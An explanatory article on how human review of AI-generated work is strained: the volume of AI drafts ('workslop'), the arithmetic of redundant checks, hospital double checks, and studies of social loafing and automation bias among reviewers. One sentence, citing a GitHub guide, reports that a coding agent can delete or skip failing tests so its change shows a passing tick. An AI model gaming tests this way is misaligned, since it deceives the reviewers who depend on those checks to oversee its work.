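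Human capacity to check work could shrink as well. Gan suggests that people learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that gives its junior tasks to AI may run short of reviewers years later. This prediction is untested. Some checking may already have been lost. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group, one in five employed US adults said AI now handles all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a co-worker or contractor. A co-worker might have looked over the work before handing it back, but when AI does the task, the person who delegated it may be the only human who sees the result.

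### What makes a reviewer willing to start

Reviewers who can't check everything have to choose what to check. The practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests, once for code written by a person and once for code written by AI.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
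|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 52% | 20% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap was widest for refactoring, probably because passing tests is weak evidence that nothing else has changed. It was small for security-sensitive code only because hardly anyone would accept an unexplained change to such code, whoever wrote it. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the researchers treat these differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

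Most respondents set conditions for starting a detailed review of AI-written code. Two-thirds wanted its tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code. The most common reason for putting off a change was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 65%.

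*Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls the underlying problem "reviewability debt". A change carries this debt when it looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unclear, so the reviewer has to work these out before judging the code. Unlike verification debt, which is checking left undone, reviewability debt slows checking and so raises *κ* in Gan's formula. If working out the author's intentions doubles review time, the share of changes checked falls by as much as if the number of changes had doubled.

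Teams can make checking fairly easily manageable by asking authors to explain their changes, because an author can often explain in five minutes what a stranger would need an hour to work out. Respondents proposed asking for evidence suited to the change, such as a screenshot of a new page or a plan for undoing a database update. Some also wanted to limit how many AI-written changes one contributor could have open at once.

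The survey recorded what people said they would do. In the GitHub projects that Duma and colleagues compared, humans took part about equally often whether a person or an AI had written the change. The reluctance may have less effect on whether people review AI code than on when they review it and how much explanation they demand. It could also be stronger in a questionnaire than at work.

### Who pays for a polished draft

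The same transfer of work happens with reports and presentations. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* describes it, drawing on an industry panel at Victoria University of Wellington and conversations with organisations. "Content creators" use AI to write proposals and reports, sometimes in fields they don't know, and send them to "content reviewers", who are the experts. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Creators used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, but according to Tate and Yang these shares have now reversed.

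The reversal can happen without reviewers doing any more work. If a report once took 40 hours to write and 10 to review, and AI cuts the writing to two and a half hours, the reviewer's share of the time rises from 20% to 80%. The reviewer's load grows when drafts get worse or more of them arrive, and Tate and Yang report both. Some reviewers can't keep up and "let it go". Others burn out and leave, and their replacements may be junior staff who sign off AI content more readily. The account covers only a few organisations and its percentages are rough, but it clearly describes how the load grows.

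*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularised the term “workslop” for AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to advance the task. In their survey of US workers, 40% had received workslop in the past month and each case took almost two hours to resolve, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025).

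*Workslop*, a later survey of 962 US desk workers, allows a better estimate of the total. It found that 38% had received workslop and spent about 3.4 hours a month dealing with it. That is roughly 2% of a full-time job for recipients, or 1.3 hours a month averaged over all respondents. For most people this is a minor irritation, although the average could hide a few reviewers who lose days. Of all respondents, 52.7% admitted sending workslop. Recipients decided what counted, so the figures may include work that its author thought was good.

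Employees send workslop to peers, managers and subordinates. According to The Decoder, 40% of it in the first survey came from co-workers, 18% went from staff to managers, and 16% went from managers to staff. A survey by Founder Reports, a commercial publisher, found that 63% of top executives and vice-presidents had cleaned up work that relied on AI, compared with 38% of staff without managerial duties. Senior people receive work from more colleagues, so they would be more likely to have received a bad example even if everyone sent the same amount of workslop.

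Recipients often take workslop as a sign of laziness, perhaps unfairly. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) argues that a hollow document does not show how hard its author tried. The author may have lacked the time or expertise to see what was wrong, and managers control both through deadlines and assignments. Managers also decide who corrects the work. Telling staff to be more careful will do little to help someone whose manager has assigned them a subject they don't understand.

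Hidden AI use makes the problem harder to control. Lockey and Gillespie's University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, cited earlier, found that 61% of employees who use AI had avoided revealing it. A recipient who believes a colleague wrote a report from personal knowledge has less reason to check its citations.

### What recipients know that authors don't

Leaving all the checking to authors would also let errors through, however thorough they were, because some errors are visible only to someone who knows the client's business. A consultant could verify every citation and total in a report without discovering that one of the two sites handles all the frozen food, which the warehouse manager already knows.

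*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) divides checking in science in a similar way. Authors must verify their claims before submitting them, and peer reviewers then examine whether the evidence and reasoning are adequate. Reviewers may find problems that the authors missed, but peer review does not replace the authors' verification.

Authors also sometimes have good reason to share work before they have finished checking it. A recipient who sees a rough draft can point out within an hour that the author has misunderstood the question, before the author spends three days verifying the wrong report. De Fine Licht accepts that teams may agree to treat AI drafts as provisional, as long as no outsider relies on them. Some Microsoft employees were happy to receive such drafts if the sender said plainly that they were unfinished and what feedback would help.

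So it is better to divide checking by who knows what. The author should check whatever anyone with the sources could check, so that each reader doesn't have to. The recipient should check whether the work fits circumstances that the author could not have known about. For this to work, the recipient has to know what the author has already checked, but only 4.8% of the Microsoft respondents mentioned wanting senders to tell them. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that senders do so, and that senders who lack the expertise to judge a piece of work say that it needs review and arrange a suitable one. The consultant could have written at the top of the warehouse report that the citations were unchecked and that someone at the supermarket needed to confirm what each site stored.

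## When a second reviewer adds protection and when effort is repeated

Once an author has told a recipient what has been checked, the recipient has to decide whether to check any of it again. A second check of the same property is useful redundancy if it has a good chance of finding errors the first one missed. If it has little chance, it is duplicated review, which takes just as long. The two can look identical in a log, because the difference is whether the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

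### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a document, and neither is more likely to miss an error because the other missed it. The chance that both miss an error is 0.2 × 0.2, so 4% of errors get past the pair. Engineers use the same multiplication when they duplicate parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car whose separate brake circuits each fail one time in ten. Two circuits fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

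Reviewers are rarely as separate as brake circuits. The more general formula is

*joint miss rate* = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of errors that each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. With *q* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second reviewer then catches only 40% of what the first one missed, compared with 80% when the misses are unrelated.

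Adding a second reviewer can also change how hard both reviewers work. If sharing the task makes them relax until each misses about 45% of errors, the pair does no better than one reviewer working at full effort. If they also tend to miss the same errors, a smaller drop in effort is enough to cancel the benefit. Psychologists have measured drops in effort among pairs in the laboratory, though seldom with documents like these.

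| Arrangement | Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | – | 20% |
| Two, unrelated misses | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Two, correlated misses | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Two, less effort | 45% | 0 | 20% |
| Two, slightly less effort and correlated misses | 31% | 0.5 | 20% |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose a report contains 100 errors, and spotting 10 of them takes knowledge of the warehouses that neither reviewer has. Both miss those 10, and each also misses a random 10 of the other 90. Each reviewer's miss rate is still 20%, but about 11 errors get past both of them, instead of the 4 expected if their misses were independent. A third reviewer with the same background would catch only about one more, while someone who works at the warehouse might catch all 10.

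In an independent check, the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's verdict, so it can't influence them. Both can still miss the same errors if they lack the same knowledge. An AI reviewer can share blind spots with the AI system that wrote the draft for much the same reason.

The formula also assumes there is an error to find. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that scientific reviewers judge qualities such as novelty and significance, which nobody can verify at the time. Adding reviewers does not stop one poorly supported opinion from swaying the decision, partly because early judgements can anchor later ones. They propose that a second person check whether the review's claims are clear and supported by evidence. This is a different job from the first reviewer's, so it is less likely to duplicate work.

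### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and researchers have observed nurses doing them. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the drug and dose without being told what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that could influence the second. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, gives the example "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The second nurse then knows which answer the first expects.

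Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with medical records to identify errors.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
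| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Extent of double-checking | 92.5% primed, 1.0% independent, 6.5% incomplete or none | 26.3% double-checked |
| Odds of an error with a double check | 11% lower (from 35% lower to 21% higher) | 29% lower (from 5% to 46% lower) |

Nurses nearly always followed the rule, but only 36 of the 3,563 required checks were independent. The study therefore provides good evidence about primed checks and almost none about independent ones. Even for primed checks, the range is wide enough to include a useful benefit. The checks were also time-consuming, averaging 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

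Double checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to make them. Nurses may have asked for help when something seemed doubtful, which would give the second nurse more errors to find. Careful nurses may also have asked for checks more often and made fewer errors anyway. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't establish that hospitals should make double checks voluntary.

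Other hospital studies leave the question open. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked as required. Of all 13 studies, only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so when a study finds no benefit, readers often cannot tell whether independent checking failed or never took place.

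The good-quality study that found no significant difference was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, though its results look more encouraging for double-checking than that finding suggests. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. The wrong dose was caught by 33% of pairs under a double-check rule and 9% under a single-check rule. The wrong drug was caught by 100% and 54%, respectively. The sample was small and the two groups handled different medicines, so the rule may not explain the gap.

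The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that the review mainly shows a shortage of good studies. That is a fair objection to citing the review as proof that double checks don't work, but it isn't evidence that they are worth the time hospitals spend on them.

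Two further studies offer weak evidence for double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, a hospital audit, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the medicine. It only compared errors with other errors, so it can't show how many the checks prevented. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check didn't differ significantly from those that checked everything, although they should have done worst if the checks explained the results. Perhaps units with frequent errors had responded by introducing checks on their riskiest drugs.

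### Sagan's argument that safeguards can backfire

A useless second check wastes time, but an added safeguard can also make a system less reliable, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned against responding to the September 11 attacks simply by posting more guards at nuclear sites, and described three ways extra protection can backfire.

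An added component can cause a failure that disables all the others. Sagan's example, in extracts that Farnam Street reprints, is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures are of a kind, such as fires, that also destroys the remaining engines. Suppose the aircraft can fly on one engine and each engine fails on 10% of flights, an illustrative rate. Adding a second engine reduces the crash rate from 10% of flights to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5% and a fourth to 15.1%. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

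A reviewer can do this sort of damage by editing a document but not by commenting on it. If the partner in the warehouse example mistakenly "corrects" a transport cost after the finance specialist has finished, the error may reach the client without anyone recalculating the figure. Each additional person who can change the text late in the process adds a similar risk.

People may also work less carefully when they know that someone else is on duty, which Sagan called social shirking. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) discusses Sagan's case of two American fighter pilots who were supposed to identify a pair of helicopters independently. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Engineers can ignore this problem with brake circuits, because adding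 a backup doesn't change how the first circuit works.

Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather could stop a rubber seal in its booster rocket from working. Managers at the booster's manufacturer supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold affected both seals. Sagan argues that the backup encouraged them to take the risk, while other accounts blame pressure to launch or a culture that had gradually come to accept the danger. Similarly, an author might send a rougher draft because a reviewer will see it.

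How serious these effects are depends on assumptions that nobody had tested. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each addition leaves everyone with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If the guards' failures are otherwise unrelated, the effectiveness of the whole force works out as follows:

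| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three columns. The effect of adding more guards depends almost entirely on how quickly effort falls, and Bunn noted that no public data existed on this. Extra guards could also make each other more effective, since guards who expect to be overwhelmed may run away. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks. An organisation could test review in a similar way by planting known errors and comparing how many one, two and three reviewers find.

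A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported part of Sagan's argument. Security fell when new guards brought a growing risk of infiltrators, whereas shirking alone only wasted effort. The shirking result follows largely from the model's assumption that shirking never pushes a guard's effectiveness below 55%. The simulation doesn't show that reviewers would stop slacking at a similar point.

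In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) thought that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. The paper distinguishes related failures in which the first causes the second from those in which something external causes both. In review, the two types need different remedies. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict should help if it misleads the second reviewer, but not if both reviewers lack the same knowledge. In that case, the organisation needs a reviewer with different knowledge.

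Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis, in another reply, questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy when some of them can't do the required job. Similarly, the four people who read the warehouse report's prose provided no redundancy for its citations.

### How AI work comes to be checked twice

A brief search found no measured rate of duplicated review of AI work. The nearest figure comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey on the use of AI in code review. About 16% of respondents appear to have encountered AI comments that repeated existing ones, compared with 54% for AI comments that missed some important issues. Because the 16% counts respondents, the share of comments that were repeats could be much lower. The figure also excludes cases where a reviewer re-examines something without commenting.

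Repository data have a similar gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from AI research projects. It measured how many had a human reviewer other than the author and how many comments reviewers left per thousand lines. Neither measure shows whether two reviewers examined the same thing. Duma and colleagues looked at whether people or AI agents had reviewed each change, but a person and an agent who reviewed the same change might have commented on different faults.

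The most obvious cause of duplication is a missing record of what the first reviewer checked. If a colleague returns a report with the message "looks fine", the next reviewer can't tell whether the colleague recalculated the costs or only read the summary. A careful reviewer then starts again, while a busy one assumes that the work is done.

Managers can make this worse by responding to each error with another check of the same kind. Human Reliability describes an industrial site that kept adding checks to an error-prone task until there were seven. Everyone checked at the same time, probably assuming someone else was doing it properly. The writer admits that the number may have grown in the retelling.

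Reviewers also tend to check the same things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. They most often checked the dose (48%), and fewer than 30% completed any other single item. Two such people could easily both check the dose and leave the other six items unchecked.

Something similar may happen with AI-written code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents produced redundant code at nearly twice the rate of human authors, but reviewers reacted to their changes with less anger and disgust. The paper infers that reviewers check whether code works but not whether it repeats something already in the project. Tone is weak evidence of what reviewers checked, since people may be less inclined to get angry at an AI agent. The explanation is still plausible, because reviewers can easily see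 whether tests pass but must search the rest of the project to find repeated code.

AI reviewers can also cause repeated work. Suppose one leaves 20 comments on a change, and the author fixes five and dismisses 15 as mistaken. Unless the author records why, the human reviewer has to investigate those 15 again. In the *Level Up!* survey, 45% of respondents appear to have encountered authors who did not engage with AI comments at all. The human reviewer, who may have expected the AI system to save time, then has to be the first to investigate them.

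Departments can duplicate each other's work without knowing it. A legal team and a compliance team might both confirm that a report contains no personal data, using checklists from the same template. If the template omits client confidentiality, both teams will miss it. A second department adds more protection if it checks for something different, or uses a different method to check for the same thing.

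### Two looks at one property, or one look at two

In a hypothetical case, two reviewers have two hours each to check a report with ten errors in each of four properties. A reviewer takes an hour to check one property and misses 20% of its errors. Both reviewers could check the prose and the arithmetic, or they could split the four properties between them. The table gives the expected number of errors left under each plan, assuming the reviewers miss errors independently.

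| Property | Errors at the start | Left if both check prose and arithmetic | Left if they split the properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 10 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Citations | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Legal compliance | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **20.8** | **8** |

Each plan takes four hours, but splitting the work covers four properties instead of two and leaves fewer than half as many errors overall. However, it raises the number of errors left in the prose and arithmetic from 0.8 to 4. Splitting could therefore be the worse plan if one wrong total would cost the client millions and a broken citation would cost almost nothing.

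With the same numbers, a first check of a property finds 80% of its errors. A second check finds another 16% if the reviewers' misses are unrelated, or 8% if their correlation is 0.5. If both checks take the same time, rechecking one property is better than checking a new one only when errors in the already checked property would do more than five times as much total harm as errors in the unchecked one, or more than ten times with that correlation. Some properties meet this condition, and some countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. If nobody has opened the citations in a typical report, the second reviewer should usually do that.

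Splitting checks between reviewers works better when each person takes what they are good at. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about expiry dates and the correct syringe, while physicians were more likely to notice documented allergies. But under a strict division, only one person checks each property. If the citation checker is ill or careless, nobody else will find the false references. Reviewers can also miss errors that span two people's checks, such as a correct total that the text attributes to the wrong warehouse.

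An organisation also loses a way to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose two people independently check the arithmetic, one finding 16 errors and the other 15, with 12 in common. The second person found 12 of the first person's 16, or 75%, which suggests that the second person's 15 are about 75% of all the errors and the total is about 20. Together they found 19, so about one remains. If they tend to miss the same errors, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Even so, checking a small sample of reports twice can give a manager some idea of how many errors the single checks miss in the rest.

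## Why reviewers assume that someone else has checked

Comparing two people's findings on the same document works only if both checked it. In the warehouse example, nobody opened the citations, and three of the five people who signed off the report believed that someone else had.

Psychologists have studied several causes of this behaviour. In social loafing, people make less effort when they share a task and their own contribution is not visible. In diffusion of responsibility, which is closely related, each member of a group feels less obliged to act because the others could. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers can also see polished prose, passing tests or a senior colleague's name and conclude that somebody has already checked the work. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of adding another reviewer.

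| Explanation | Effect of adding a reviewer | What should restore the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility | Everyone who knows about the others does less, even without seeing their findings | Making each person's contribution visible |
| Automation bias | A second person may trust the same machine and miss the same errors. An AI reviewer gives people one more verdict to accept | Experience of the machine's mistakes |
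| Inference from cues | Only the people who come later do less, because they see the earlier verdict or signature | Hiding the cue, or showing what lies behind it |

### Sharing a task with other people

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student then heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, but was actually a recording. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other student was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were.

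The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggested that a group dilutes both responsibility and blame, and that a bystander who can't see the others may assume one of them is already helping. Reviewers make the same kind of assumption when they think a colleague has already checked an output. Students also said that the presence of others had made no difference to them, so asking reviewers whether they rely on their colleagues' checks may not reveal much.

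Adding bystanders barely changed the victim's chance of getting help. Each bystander helped 62% of the time in groups of two and 31% of the time in groups of five. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would help was 1 − 0.38², or 86%, with two bystanders and 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, with five. A lone bystander helped 85% of the time, and did so sooner. The samples were small, with 13 students in two of the conditions and 26 in the other. A seizure also needs only one person to respond, whereas a report with 20 errors can benefit from every careful reader.

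Monitoring a machine is closer to reviewing AI work. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants did mental arithmetic and changed coolant while an automated system diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. They could check each of its 144 diagnoses against the raw readings. Some worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

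People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85, or 25% fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was 11% more than one person working alone, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The gap widened during the session because people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners checked slightly less.

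The automation never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort but not missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both. People in pairs who expected only a joint evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. People in pairs who expected individual feedback after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person. Automation bias can't easily explain the difference, because both groups of pairs monitored the same automation and differed only in the feedback they expected.

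A colleague can also make people more careful. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote programs with an AI assistant, either alone or with another person. AI-generated code made up a smaller share of what people with a human partner submitted, and those who shared the assistant with their partner felt most responsible for understanding its suggestions before using them. One participant did not want to look reliant on AI in front of another programmer. These partners could see what each other did, while the people in the chemical-plant experiment sat behind partitions and had been told not to talk.

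### Seeing the earlier verdict

Office reviewers usually work one after another, and the later ones often know what the earlier ones concluded. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two 2022 experiments in which Cymek and Manzey tested sequential checking in another simulated chemical plant. When the second checker couldn't see the first one's verdicts, neither loafed. When the second checker saw verdicts from a highly reliable partner, that checker inspected far less, but the first checker did not. These second checkers didn't put the effort they saved into their other work. Even so, pairs in both experiments found more defects than people working alone.

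The result suggests that checkers relaxed more because of what they inferred from the earlier verdict than because of social loafing, since those who knew about a partner but couldn't see a verdict did not relax. It is unclear why people loafed when working at the same time as a partner but not when working in sequence without seeing the verdict.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks that were attributed to the first but generated by a script. The script marked every target in the first three blocks of 80 images and none in the last block.

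| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second inspector blind** | | | | |
| Targets found per block, out of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| **Second inspector saw marks** | | | | |
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

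Pairs clearly beat individuals in both experiments. The blind pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 64% that two people working alone would be expected to find between them. Second inspectors who saw marks spent 21% less time per image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the 21% difference may be because first inspectors took extra care, knowing that somebody would see their marks.

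Each group had about 20 people, so the experiments could reliably detect only large differences and may have missed a modest amount of loafing. The pairs were also artificial. The computers were not connected to each other, and Cymek combined the two inspectors' scores afterwards, so no second inspector built on a real partner's findings.

A previous checker's reputation seems to matter when the evidence supports it. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) describes a document-checking experiment in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors if the first was highly reliable, but not if the first was less reliable. In an experiment by Bertović, which Cymek also describes, some inspectors were told that their predecessor was highly experienced, and others only that somebody had gone before them. Both groups found the same number of flaws. The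 predecessor had caught only 66% of the flaws, so the inspectors could see that the reputation was undeserved. Office reviewers rarely see such evidence, because nobody lists the errors that a senior colleague missed.

Talking while checking may also reduce accuracy. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate at matching one item against another than at critical analysis, which is much of the work of reviewing a report.

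### When a machine has gone first

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as the consultant in the warehouse example did by accepting invented studies. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as a programmer might after reading "no issues found" from an AI reviewer.

A second person may not help much with either. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite two aviation experiments, published in 2000 and 2001, in which two-person crews made about as many of these errors as individuals. The crew members may have trusted the automation equally, or each may have relied on the other. The experiments didn't record how much anyone checked, so they can't show which.

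Accountability may reduce the bias. In a simulated cockpit, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to it. In a similar simulation, experimenters tried to make professional pilots feel accountable, but the pilots' performance did not change significantly. People may need to believe that they are accountable, and telling them so doesn't guarantee that they will.

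Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested the combination of teamwork and automation in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). They asked 42 students to spend about 90 minutes searching 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some students received boards on which a robot arm had already marked defects. The others worked alone, while the robot supposedly inspected a different set. The robot correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images, but missed five of the 24 in the last block.

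The students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and the students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, spent about the same time on it and said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. If so, logging how long someone spends on a document would not reveal the problem.

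The result is suggestive but weak. It appears to be significant only on a one-sided test. On a two-sided test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% or 7% of the time. The students working alone had also practised finding unmarked defects for three blocks, whereas the others had only seen defects that were marked. The experiment also can't separate social loafing from automation bias, since a student who had learned that the marks were perfect would have searched less attentively whether or not the robot felt like a teammate.

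The robot did not make the overall result worse either. It found 91 of the 96 defects, so with its human partner it would have reached about 94, or 98%, if the partner kept the robot's correct marks. Students working alone found about 80%. They were better than the robot's partners at finding the defects it had missed, but an employer would still prefer the combination if a real robot were that reliable.

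People can feel more responsible when they work with an AI system than with another person. In one of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in processing bank loans. On a 100-point scale, they rated their own responsibility at 48 when their teammate was an AI system and 41 when it was a person. This counts against the idea that responsibility simply passes to the machine, but it doesn't show that people check more. The students who followed the robot also felt responsible, yet they missed more defects.

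### What clean code and passing tests suggest

Reviewers often have no earlier verdict to go on, only signs of quality. *More Code, Less Reuse* is the best-known attempt to connect such signs with weaker review. It found that AI-written code was more redundant than human-written code but drew milder comments from reviewers. The study measured redundancy by comparing each new function with those already in the project and scoring the change by its closest match, with 1 as a perfect match. Across 617 pull requests in one project, crewAI, AI-written changes averaged 0.29 and human-written ones 0.15. The 0.29 does not mean that 29% of the AI's code was duplicated.

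To gauge reviewers' reactions, the researchers ran an emotion classifier on comments from 3,858 pull requests in Python projects. The classifier was trained on general English, in which words such as "kill" and "abort" rarely refer to stopping a program. The researchers suggest that plausible code may make reviewers less vigilant, but they did not measure vigilance or whether reviewers had noticed the redundant functions.

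GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* goes further and says that, according to this research, reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code. But the study measured the tone of comments, and a reviewer can reject a change politely. The guide is more useful on why passing tests can mislead. If a coding agent's change fails the tests, the agent can delete a test or make the system skip it, and the page will then show the usual green tick. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the tick without also checking what happened to the tests.

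Reviewers' own accounts suggest the opposite. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65% of software practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 44% said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These are stated intentions, and reviewers may be less strict when they have 30 changes waiting.

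Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as the work of a person or an AI system made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex and so harder to follow. If that holds in ordinary work, reviewers' mistakes come more from being unable to follow the code, and having to judge it by how it looks, than from trusting AI authors.

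### Naming one person at Meta

The best field evidence on diffusion of responsibility in review comes from Meta, where programmers can send a code change to a whole team instead of choosing one person to review it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that each team member was leaving such changes to the others. In spring 2023 they ran a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, changes addressed only to a team went to the team as usual. For the other half, software also named one reviewer, picked at random from the three it considered most suitable.

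Naming an individual reviewer reduced the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. One developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but changes that already had an individual reviewer did not take significantly longer. Meta then adopted the method for all changes addressed only to a team.

The trial shows that people start or finish reviews sooner when a request has a name on it. Rigby and colleagues did not count the errors reviewers found, so the trial doesn't show that they find more. The time reviewers spent on each change did not differ significantly between the groups, so they apparently neither rushed nor became more thorough. Some of the gain may also have come from the software choosing a suitable person, since the trial had no group in which the software named an unsuitable one.

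### How far the laboratory results apply to office work

Most of the experiments used students, who worked for an hour or two on an unfamiliar task with a stranger or an imaginary partner. They looked for a cracked component or a hidden letter, which was either there or not. A reviewer of a consultancy report, by contrast, has to decide whether a study supports a claim, and two experts may disagree about that.

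Nobody in the laboratory risked losing a client or a promotion by missing a defect, so real reviewers might try harder. But participants knew that researchers were studying them, which tends to keep people diligent. Cymek expects that loafing could be greater in workplaces where people feel less observed. Real reviewers may also work with the same colleagues for years, and they may learn who is careful or stop thinking about it.

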